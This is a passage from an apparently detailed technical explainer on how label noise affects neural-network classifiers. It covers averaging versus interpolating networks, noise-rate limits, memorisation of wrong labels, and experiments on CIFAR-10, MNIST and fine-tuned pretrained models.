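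The table only covers images whose true class is certain. Oyen and colleagues' formula for the recorded probabilities gives the same limits for uncertain images, but only by assuming that all the remaining probability lies on classes whose errors go to the class in question. Consider a badly written digit that is a 2 with probability 70% and a 3 with probability 30%, in a dataset where 40% of the 2s are labeled "3" and 40% of the 3s are labeled "4". The digit's recorded label is "2" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and "3" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%. An averaging network classifies it as a 3, although the noise rate is below the limit and the digit is more than twice as likely to be a 2. With this noise, the network chooses 3 over 2 once the probability of a 3 exceeds 25%, instead of 50%.

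### A boundary at 0.714

The same shift is easier to follow with two classes. Suppose annotators record 30% of pedestrians as background and never make the opposite mistake. If the true probability of a pedestrian is p, the recorded probability is q = 0.7p. An averaging network answers "pedestrian" when q exceeds one half, which means when

p > 0.5/0.7 = 0.714.

For every input with p between 0.5 and 0.714, the network answers "background" even though a pedestrian is more likely. More data does not help, because the network has estimated q correctly. Another averaging network trained on a fresh dataset from the same annotators would make the same mistake on the same inputs, so the mistakes match. For general rates, where α is the share of pedestrians recorded as background and β the share of background recorded as pedestrians, the boundary lies at

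p = (½ − β)/(1 − α − β).

If α and β are equal, the threshold for reporting a pedestrian stays at one half, which is the uniform case. If β is zero and α reaches 50%, the threshold reaches 1 and the network never reports a pedestrian.

The damage depends on how many inputs fall between the old boundary and the new one. At p = 0.6, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time and the averaging network 60%. Just below 0.714, the figures are 28.6% and 71.4%, a ratio of 2.5. That is the largest ratio possible, and it agrees with the factor that Priebe and colleagues take from Lugosi's work,

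1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2·max(α, β)),

which for α = 0.3 and β = 0 is also 2.5. They print it as the value that the error converges to, but the error gets there only if every uncertain input sits right at the new boundary. Where the best classifier makes no errors at all, 2.5 times nothing is nothing. Menon and colleagues cite the same observation for noise that depends on the input: if the classes are perfectly separable, the classifier with the fewest errors does not change, provided that flips stay below one half everywhere.

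One-sided noise below 50% is therefore harmless for sharp images in daylight, because hardly any patch has a p between 0.5 and 0.714. But it causes errors at dusk, in rain and on distant figures, where a second detector is most needed.

### How many labels it takes to outvote the flips

The limits above describe an unlimited supply of data. With a finite number of labels, the flips can win by luck. Suppose n similar images all show pedestrians, there are two classes, and each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority label is wrong if more than half of the n labels are. Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos uses for such calculations, bounds the probability that an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ξ or more:

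P ≤ 2·exp(−2nξ²).

The expected share of wrong labels is ε, so they need an excess of ξ = ½ − ε to win. Setting the right-hand side to 1% and solving for n gives a number of labels that is certain to be enough. The exact binomial calculation gives a lower number:

| Noise rate | Labels that suffice by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels needed by the binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 |
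| 30% | 67 | 31 |
| 40% | 265 | about 130 |
| 45% | 1,060 | about 540 |

Each time the noise rate gets twice as close to 50%, training takes about four times as many labels. Equivalently, a label with noise rate ε is worth roughly (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, which is 16% at 30% noise. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) derives a related figure from information theory, by which a label at 30% noise carries about 12% of the information of a clean one.

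With more classes, random flips spread over more wrong labels, so the correct label can be the most common even when most labels are wrong. At 80% noise and ten classes, about 200 similar images are enough for the correct label to be the most common 99% of the time. With only two classes, the wrong label would usually be more common at that rate.

Random flips don't reliably average out for rare inputs. If a dataset contains 1,000 groups of 11 similar images and 30% of the labels are flipped between two classes, the wrong label is in the majority in about 78 groups. Both detectors could learn all 78 mistakes if they share the dataset, even though the flips were random. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so 31 labels from one contractor following one faulty guideline count as a single vote.

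### MNIST with a hundred random labels for each clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how close real networks come to these limits. Most experiments flip a share of the labels in a fixed dataset, so more noise also means fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping all the clean examples and adding α randomly labeled examples for each clean one. They drew the random labels from all classes, including the correct one, and tested every network on clean images.

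| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Wrong labels (computed) | Limit | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 90% | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 90% | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 99.9% | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (top-5) |

The ImageNet figure is not comparable with the others because it is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. In the MNIST test, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, where random labeling alone would give 10.1. The choice of network mattered a great deal at that noise level. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy.

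Most of the noisy examples were copies of the clean images with new labels. A network cannot reproduce contradictory labels for the same image, so this design prevents it from memorising the noise. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers used MNIST with 2,500 clean labels and drew the noisy examples either from the same 2,500 images or from the rest of the dataset. They found essentially no difference. The test covered only moderate noise, because MNIST's other 57,500 training images allow at most 23 noisy examples per clean one.

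Their explanation follows the averaging argument into the training program. A network updates its weights after each batch of examples, 128 in most of these experiments, using the average of the corrections that the examples call for. Corrections from random labels point in all directions and mostly cancel, whereas those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made a small network more robust on MNIST. Rolnick and colleagues also worked out the loss that an infinitely large batch would produce:

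−log ŷ_true − (α/K)·Σ_k log ŷ_k,

where ŷ_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. The second term is smallest when all the ŷ_k are equal. Uniform noise therefore pulls the network toward being unsure, and never toward a particular wrong class. A network trained directly on this loss, without any noisy labels, lost no accuracy as α grew.

A network needs more clean labels when there is more noise. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random labels, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The squared rule predicts a similar increase, from 2,000 to about 9,300. With α random labels per clean label, the correct label's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 + α, so the total number of labels must grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean labels as 1 + α.

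Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favours particular wrong classes. Using MNIST with twenty noisy labels per clean one, they gradually skewed the noise from uniform to a level at which the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. They skewed it toward the digits most easily confused with the correct one, toward those least easily confused with it, or toward digits in random order. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to the uniform case until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Few MNIST digits are truly ambiguous, so this result fits the condition for clear-cut images, but the test could hardly have detected a moved boundary like the one at 0.714. The noise also depended only on the class, not on the image, so we can't use this test to draw conclusions about scooter riders either.

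### Why concentrated flips do damage at low rates

Suppose there are two classes, every input belongs unambiguously to one of them, and 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a network that averages over labels makes no mistakes. The error is highest when the wrong labels are concentrated in a region where they make up slightly more than half of the labels. That region can hold almost 20% of the inputs, and the network gets all of them wrong. In general, a noise rate of ε can produce an error rate anywhere from zero to just under 2ε.

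Oyen and colleagues' worst-case label noise, GapMax, flips the inputs whose true class is most probable relative to the runner-up, and gives them the runner-up's label. This creates a new boundary in the middle of a class, which does more harm than flips near an existing boundary. If 55% of similar inputs are pedestrians, a network that switches to "background" raises its error only from 45% to 55%, but if all of them are pedestrians, the same switch raises its error from 0% to 100%. Oyen and colleagues conclude that any evaluation using label noise that doesn't depend on the input is too optimistic.

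They tested this on artificial data, where they knew all the probabilities: points in a plane, from up to ten overlapping clusters, with 100 training points per class. On each noisy dataset they trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units five times. Under uniform noise the accuracy on clean labels stayed high up to a point that depended on the number of classes, and then fell steeply. Under single-target flips it fell at 50%. They also tried five kinds of noise that depend on the input:

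| Name | Which points flip most often |
|---|---|
| Uniform-x | all equally |
| Resampling | points that are untypical of their class |
| Inverse resampling | points that are typical of their class |
| GapMin | points near a boundary |
| GapMax | points far from any boundary |

GapMax lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%, far below the limits for uniform or class-conditional noise. Uniform-x, where only the choice of wrong label depends on the point, did not differ significantly from class-conditional noise, so the choice of which points flip matters most. In five dimensions GapMax was again the most harmful at low rates, but the difference between input-dependent and class-conditional noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

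The evidence from real images is weaker. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Oyen and colleagues summarised each image with a hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. For class-conditional noise they flipped labels between classes whose average hashes were close. For input-dependent noise they used the distance from each image's own hash to the averages of neighbouring classes. They did not use the GapMax rule here, and all four training methods they compared were designed to cope with noise or are known to help with it. Averaged over those methods, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was:

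| Noise rate | One wrong class: by class | One wrong class: by image | Five wrong classes: by class | Five wrong classes: by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| 60% | 18.1% | 31.6% | 67.8% | 62.5% |

The second column clearly shows the 50% limit. But at 20% noise, making the noise depend on the image lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and at 40% noise with a single wrong class, it raised accuracy. The claim that concentrated noise does damage at low rates rests on the arithmetic above and on the artificial data. These image tests neither refute it nor add much support.

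It is also unclear how common the worst case is. Oyen and colleagues expect most real errors to be the mild kind, made on ambiguous inputs such as blurred photographs. A wrong instruction causes GapMax-like errors, because annotators who follow it mislabel even clear images, such as one of a person on a scooter in full sunlight. For ordinary human mistakes, Zhu and colleagues made an estimate by fitting simple classifiers to the clean labels and to the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, 40% of which are wrong. They conjecture that the most probable label differs between the two sets for at most 4% of images. A simple classifier trained on the worst labels, using image features from a network that had learned without labels, was 95.71% accurate. Zhu and colleagues also proved that where the most probable clean and noisy labels differ, no method trained only on the noisy data can reliably avoid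 the error. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar result for two classes, with an unavoidable error proportional to the noise level.

Theory about the training process itself is less developed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes the training of a two-layer network in exact detail, but only under random flips, and leaves input-dependent noise for future work.

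### Patterned and random errors at the same rate

If concentrated errors are the harmful ones, labels from a model should do more damage than random flips at the same rate, because the model makes the same mistake on all similar images. Xu and colleagues tested this on three sets of medical images, using labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On tissue slides, networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower than networks trained with random flips. They scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin lesions, but about 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays.

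Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to information that BiomedCLIP's errors preserved. The X-ray task has 15 separate labels, but BiomedCLIP could only judge coarsely whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal. An abnormal X-ray is more likely to show any given disease, so a label that is wrong about the disease still carries information about it. Random flips at the same rate destroy that information. The benefit varied by label, since BiomedCLIP's own AUC for "No Finding" was 0.284, well below chance.

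*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a clearer case in reward modelling, where a network learns from people's ratings to score a language model's answers. When the experimenters shifted the ratings systematically, performance on clean data stayed nearly constant, because the model learns the thresholds between ratings and can move them to compensate. It needs only the order of the answers, which a rater who is always one point too generous still gets right. Performance fell steadily as more of the ratings were made random, and was near chance when all of them were.

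## Networks that fit every label and reproduce the noise

An averaging network misclassifies blurred pedestrians only if most patches like them carry the wrong label. A large neural network can instead reproduce a wrong label for the one image that carries it. An interpolating network has been trained until it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. The limits of 50% and 90% do not apply to it, and its errors on new images can reflect the label noise whatever the noise rate.

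### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the relabeled images. Because the labels had nothing to do with the images, a network could fit them only by memorizing the label of each of the 50,000 training images.

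| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| three hidden layers, fully connected | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fit the random training labels almost perfectly, although their accuracy on new images was necessarily at chance. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, and about 90% with weight decay and dropout, two standard precautions against overfitting. AlexNet, however, did not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can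 represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any of these networks had.

Experiments with partly random labels count against the argument that networks average out label noise. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as more labels were randomized. If the networks had averaged out the noise, test error would have stayed low until nearly all the labels were random.

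Storing the errors takes little room. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) identifies the amount every interpolating model must store as H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped, this is about 0.88 bits per example, or 44,000 bits for 50,000 images. How the stored errors affect predictions on new images is a separate question, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless.

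### Cats labelled as objects

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied where an interpolating network makes errors. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, "animal" and "object", so the labels no longer identified cats as a separate group. They then changed the label of each cat to "object" with probability 30% and left all other labels correct, which made 3% of the 50,000 training labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet on this data to zero training error.

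The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, even though 97% of the labels are right. The other animals were largely unaffected, although the labels do not distinguish a cat from a horse.

Nakkiran and Bansal's network behaved more like a sampler than a majority vote. A sampler answers class k with probability q_k, the share of similar inputs labelled k. A majority vote among similar images would have classified nearly every cat correctly, since 70% of cats were labelled "animal". The randomness comes from training, so a network trained on a fresh sample may classify the same cat photograph differently.

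If annotators randomly labeled 30% of blurred pedestrians as background, a detector that reproduces this noise misses about three in ten of them. Label errors spread evenly over 2% of the dataset make about 2% of the detector's answers wrong.

Nakkiran and Bansal use "distributional generalization" to mean that the whole pattern of a model's outputs is about the same on training and test data, including which kinds of input get which answers. Ordinary generalization requires only that the model's average error be about the same. An interpolating network outputs the recorded labels on its training data, so its outputs on new data should resemble the recorded labels, including their mistakes.

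### From a step to a diagonal

Nakkiran and Bansal varied the flip rate to test whether a trained network predicts the majority label or reproduces the noise. They relabelled images of CIFAR-10's first class as the second with probability p, trained a WideResNet to zero training error for each p between 0 and 1, and measured how often it made the same confusion on test images. A network that predicted the majority label would make no such confusions when p was below 50% and would confuse every image when p was above it, while one that reproduced the noise would confuse a fraction p of the images. The measured rate was close to p. At p = 40%, the network misclassified about 40% of the test images in that class.

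An interpolating network, which acts like a sampler, does worse than an averaging one when wrong labels are the minority and slightly better when they are the majority. At p = 80%, a majority vote gets every image of the class wrong, while a sampler gets about a fifth of them right.

Another experiment added noise to all ten classes at once. For each class, two wrong classes were drawn at random. Each training label stayed correct with probability 50% and changed to one of the two wrong classes with probabilities 20% and 30%. The correct label was still the most probable for every class, so a network that averaged out the noise could have scored as well as one trained on clean labels. Instead, the WideResNet's test errors went to the same two wrong classes in nearly the same proportions as in the training labels. Decision trees grown until each leaf held a single example did the same on DNA,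 wine and mushroom data, and so did a kernel classifier (a model that compares each input with the stored training examples) on MNIST.

Networks do not always reproduce the noise in full. In the CIFAR-10N experiments, Wei and colleagues' networks reached 86.69% accuracy after training on artificial noise at a rate of 40.21%. Networks that reproduced the noise at its full rate would have scored about 56%, so these must have averaged out much of it.

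### What the network has to be able to tell apart

The cat experiment works only if the network can tell cats from other animals. To state this exactly, Nakkiran and Bansal define a distinguishable feature. Let L be a rule that divides all inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Take n inputs, label each with its group, train a model of the given type on them, and test it on a new input x. L is a distinguishable feature if

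Pr[f(x) = L(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

for a small ε. The definition depends on the type of model, the training procedure and the amount of data, and it ignores the labels that the developers really want to predict. Their feature calibration conjecture then says that for an interpolating model and every such L,

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ε (L(x), y),

where f is now trained on the recorded labels y, and ≈ε means that no event differs in probability by more than ε between the two sides. In words, within every group that the model could learn to recognise, its answers on new inputs occur in the same proportions as the recorded labels. This should hold for all such groups at once, although nobody points them out during training.

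The groups need not involve label noise. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but it distinguishes dogs from everything else 98.4% of the time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as some kind of terrier, though often the wrong dogs. In the simplest case L puts all inputs in one group, and the conjecture then concerns only the overall share of each answer. Consistent with this, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* reports that label noise lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on individual images but left the ten classes with almost exactly equal shares of its 10,000 test answers. A detector that reports the right number of pedestrians per hour can therefore still be wrong about which patches contain them.

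A fully connected network does not reproduce the cat result. On the original CIFAR-10 classes it is wrong about 37% of the time and cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, so "cat" is not a distinguishable feature for it. It can separate animals from objects with an error of about 8%. Since 5% of all training animals are labeled "object", the conjecture predicts that the network will label about 5% of animals as objects, but not which animals. The network can therefore mislabel dogs and deer, even though their training labels were all correct.

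Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the simple one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If cats are a distinguishable feature for this classifier, the nearest neighbour of a test cat is almost always another cat. If nearest neighbours are also roughly a random draw from the training set, that neighbour is roughly a random training cat, so it has the label "object" about 30% of the time. Interpolating networks seem to share this local behaviour, but the support for the conjecture in their case is experimental. Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they cannot yet specify the classifiers and datasets for which it holds.

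A stronger version of the claim applies to individual inputs. In an experiment on MNIST, zeros were labeled as ones with probability 40%, and 100 kernel classifiers were each trained on 5,000 randomly chosen images with fresh label noise. For a typical test image, the 100 classifiers predicted each label almost as often as the noise process would assign it, with an average distance of 0.036 between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Different training runs therefore put the errors on different zeros. This also explains why ensembles, which combine several models by a vote, break the conjecture. Each model acts like a random draw from the possible labels, and a vote over many draws recovers the most probable label. If eleven independent models each had a 30% chance of misreading any given cat, their majority vote would misread about 8% of cats.

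### How often two interpolating networks agree

Nakkiran and Bansal's second conjecture concerns two classifiers f₁ and f₂ of the same type, trained on separate samples from the same source:

Pr[f₁(x) = y] ≈ Pr[f₁(x) = f₂(x)].

Two networks that fit every training label are conjectured to agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the test labels. If each is right half the time on a ten-class problem, they should agree on about 50% of inputs. They would agree on only about 28% if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Experiments supported the conjecture for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel classifiers, and for decision trees on 92 small tabular datasets, including classifiers with high error rates.

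The result follows directly for samplers. The second network's answer and the recorded test label are both drawn from the same probabilities q_k, so the first network matches each equally often. In the cat experiment, two networks that draw independently agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cats, including the 9% that both label "object". Each network also matches a noisy test label 58% of the time, but it matches the clean label for 70% of cats. The test labels in the conjecture therefore have to come from the same noisy source as the training labels, and the agreement rate does not estimate accuracy on clean labels.

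The conjecture also holds only on average. For a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, agreement and test accuracy differed by 0.8 percentage points over the whole test set. The average gap for individual images was 13 points, but gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. On some images, most pairs of classifiers gave the same answer even though it was often wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal tested and rejected the simple explanation that each image is either easy for all classifiers or a pure guess for all of them. They left the mechanism unexplained.

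### Why correct patterns come first

Early in training, a network that will eventually fit every label usually resembles an averaging one. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later memorised the wrong labels.

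The reason lies in how training weights its corrections. With cross-entropy, each example changes the network in proportion to p − y, where p is the probability that the network gives a class and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. Take 100 similar pedestrian patches, 30 of them labelled "background":

| Network's probability of "pedestrian" | Pull from the 70 correct labels | Pull from the 30 wrong labels |
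|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 70 × 0.5 = 35 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
| 70% | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 |
| 95% | 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 | 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 |

At the start, all examples count equally, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns. If the network had to give all 100 patches the same answer, training would settle at a 70% probability of "pedestrian", where the pulls from correct and wrong labels balance, and the network would label every patch "pedestrian". A large network can also use details specific to each patch, such as a shadow or the shape of a coat. On those details, each wrongly labelled patch pulls more than twice as hard as a correctly labelled one, so continued training uses them to fit the thirty wrong labels one by one.

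Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier separating two clouds of points memorises wrong labels when the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early in training it gets better at predicting the true classes of the mislabelled examples, but if training continues indefinitely it fits every wrong label.

Developers can exploit the order by early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. This removes the cat effect, because an early-stopped ResNet does not yet label 30% of the cats as objects in either the training or the test set. Nakkiran and Bansal also compared a WideResNet's error tables on training and test images at several points in training. The two stayed close throughout, with the noise appearing in the test answers as the network fitted it in the training set. Stronger regularization, which penalizes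 complex solutions more heavily, had a similar effect on a kernel classifier and moved it closer to the majority vote. The held-out labels can contain errors if those errors are random, because random flips preserve the expected ranking of classifiers. Errors from a faulty guideline may change that ranking.

Models can memorise wrong labels before they learn the correct pattern. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, and the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. They quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy on new problems rose substantially only much later. Stopping training early would have left models that had memorised the errors but had not learned to calculate.

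### What current pretrained models do

Most of the results above come from networks trained from scratch. Developers now often fine-tune a model pretrained on a large general dataset, which means they continue its training on their own labels. How long they do this strongly affects whether the model averages over the noisy labels or fits every one.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned two image models pretrained on ImageNet, a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt. For the Vision Transformer, they counted the training images on which the model's answer differed from the recorded label:

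| Training labels | Wrong labels | Model disagrees after 2 epochs | Model disagrees after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |

After two epochs (passes through the training data), the model disagreed with about as many labels as were wrong, as an averaging network would. The disagreements fell mostly on the mislabeled images, since the loss alone separated wrong from right labels in the "worst" set with an AUC of 0.98. After 40 epochs the model had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels. The researchers deliberately trained well past the point of highest test accuracy, so this result does not represent careful practice. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two pretrained language models,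 also fitted most of their wrong labels over 20 epochs, though three of five RoBERTa runs on one task did not.

Fitting the noisy labels lowered test accuracy. Li and colleagues used the fitted models to flag suspect examples, removed them and trained again from the same starting point. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average and by 28 to 47 points under 60% uniform noise. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. A network that averaged over the noisy labels should have lost little accuracy at 60% uniform noise, which is well below the 90% limit for ten classes.

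Results for larger language models are mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative, flipped a share of the training labels at random, and tested on clean reviews. The last row below gives the accuracy of a perfect sampler, computed from each model's accuracy with clean training labels.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
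|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| sampler | – | 75–77% | 67–68% | 58–59% |

At 20% noise, all three models were far above the sampler and close to what averaging predicts. At 40%, Qwen2 fell to the sampler's level, but Llama-2 did not. Qwen2 may have memorised the flips, but an averaging model with too few examples can also fail this close to 50%. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points probably reflect variation between runs. The number of trainable weights mattered little for GPT-2. At 40% noise, it scored 73.9% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

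A more restrictive approach freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small classifier on its outputs. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, call this the dominant approach in medical image classification. They trained such classifiers with early stopping on photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. With 40% uniform noise, the average loss was 2.12 on wrong labels and 1.58 on correct ones. A classifier that had memorised the wrong labels would have a loss near zero on them, so these classifiers did not fit every label.

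Its balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share classified correctly, still fell from 68.4% with clean labels to 53.9% at 20% noise and 45.4% at 40%. A sampler would have scored about 56% and 43%. Class imbalance is a likely reason, because balanced accuracy gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The dataset has 12,875 images of its most common class and 239 of its rarest, so uniform flips at 20% would put the rarest class's label on about 370 images of the most common class and leave it on only about 190 of its own. Avoiding interpolation is therefore not enough to make random noise harmless.

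Large models can also memorise wrong labels without applying them widely. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned wrong answers to four-digit additions and to questions that require combining two facts. Even when they returned a memorised wrong answer, the models computed the intermediate results of the correct calculation, and disrupting that calculation also impaired their recall of the memorised answer. In many cases the memorisation had little effect on new problems. *Captured by Captions* (2025) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions. Shuffling the captions of 500 of 5,000 examples barely changed the average memorisation score of the clean examples, which was 0.440 with shuffling and 0.438 without. These results are hard to reconcile with a sampler that reproduces noise at its full rate, and they suggest that what holds for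 a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 may not hold for language models.

A network that fits noisy labels can do well on ordinary test data and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that alter the answer. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved that fitting noisy labels exactly causes this vulnerability. Intuitively, each memorised error creates a small region around a training image where the model answers wrongly, and uniform noise spreads these regions throughout the data. Paleka and Sanyal also found that uniform noise does nearly as much harm as wrong labels chosen to do the most damage at the same rate, and more harm than typical human errors. In networks that average out label noise, by contrast, human errors do more harm than uniform noise.

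As Li and colleagues point out, training accuracy on the recorded labels shows whether a model has fitted the noise in them. If 2% of a pedestrian detector's training labels are random errors and its training accuracy levels off near 98%, it has probably averaged the errors out. If its accuracy reaches 100%, it has memorised them, and its test errors are likely to include some of the same kind. This check works only for errors without a pattern. If annotators consistently recorded people on scooters as background, a detector can reach 100% on those labels without memorising exceptions.

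## How networks learn consistent mislabelling as if it were true

Developers can't tell from training accuracy whether a pedestrian detector has memorised its wrong labels image by image or learned a rule that produces them. To find out, they would have to leave a wrongly labelled image out of the training data and train again. The error on that image disappears if it was memorised but remains if the detector learned a rule.

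### Inclusion and exclusion probability

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman turned this test into a definition. Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values, so the same dataset yields a slightly different network h each time. For an example with input x and recorded label ỹ in a training set S, the memorisation score is

mem = Pr[h(x) = ỹ after training on S] − Pr[h(x) = ỹ after training on S without this example].

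The first term is the inclusion probability and the second is the exclusion probability. A score near 1 means that the network returns the label only because it trained on that very example. For cases from the earlier sections, the values would be roughly:

| Recorded label | Network | Inclusion | Exclusion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man in a grey coat as "background", a slip | averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
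| the same slip | interpolating | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat as "object", like 30% of cats | sampler | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| person on a scooter as "background", like 95% of riders | either | 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 |
| clear photograph, correct label | either | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slip that an averaging network ignores has a score of zero and the scooter label has a score near zero, but only the scooter label makes the detector miss people. Their exclusion probabilities differ. Of 100 detectors trained without this photograph, at least 95 would still answer "background", because they learned that answer from the other riders. Correcting this one label would therefore not fix the error, although correcting a memorised slip would. By these measures the scooter label looks almost the same as the correct label in the last row.

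The exclusion probability also depends on what stays in the dataset. Suppose the tired annotator's slip covered a whole video clip, so that forty consecutive frames of the man in the grey coat are all labelled "background". If the developers leave out one frame, the detector still learns the wrong label from the other thirty-nine, so the missing frame's exclusion probability is high although nobody followed a wrong rule. To predict what a detector trained on other footage would do, the developers would have to leave out the whole clip.

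### 1,500 networks trained on human errors

Computing the score exactly would mean retraining the network many times for every example. Feldman and a co-author proposed estimating it by training many networks, each on a random part of the data, and comparing, for each example, the networks that were trained on it with those that were not.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, applied the shortcut to CIFAR-10N, using the version with one worker's label per image. They set aside a pool of wrong labels and an equal number of correct ones, and trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, each without a random 30% of the pool. Each label in the pool was therefore left out of training for about 450 networks and included for about 1,050, enough to estimate each probability to within about five percentage points. They then repeated the procedure with artificial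 class-conditional labels.

Lim and colleagues expected the human errors to have lower memorisation scores than the artificial ones, because a network can learn patterned errors from one another. Instead, a larger share of the artificial errors had low scores. The score is the probability that a network returns an example's given label after training on that example, minus the probability that it does so when the example is left out. It is therefore low when both probabilities are high and also when both are low. When the researchers plotted the two separately, both were low for many artificial errors, which means that the network did not return the wrong label even after training on it. More of the human errors had two high probabilities, and these are the labels that the networks had learned as rules.

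The result also shows that these networks did not fit every label. This agrees with the accuracy figures of Wei and colleagues, whose networks averaged out much of the artificial noise but less of the human noise.

Lim and colleagues examined the human errors for which both probabilities exceeded 0.6, a threshold they chose because human errors were visibly denser above it. For each of these errors, more than 60% of the networks trained without the image still gave the worker's wrong label. The true percentages are probably a little higher, because half of the pool consisted of wrong labels, and removing part of it left each network with somewhat cleaner data than CIFAR-10N.

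Lim and colleagues then mapped the CIFAR-10 images. CLIP converted each image into a list of numbers, and t-SNE, which plots such lists in two dimensions, placed similar images close together. Images whose wrong labels the networks had learned formed tight groups inside the area of the correct class, most visibly among the deer and the cats. The wrong label was usually that of the nearest other class. One group of deer was labelled "horse", and a group of airplanes was labelled "ship" or "bird". Since t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are, the map is weaker evidence than the exclusion probabilities, which don't depend on t-SNE.

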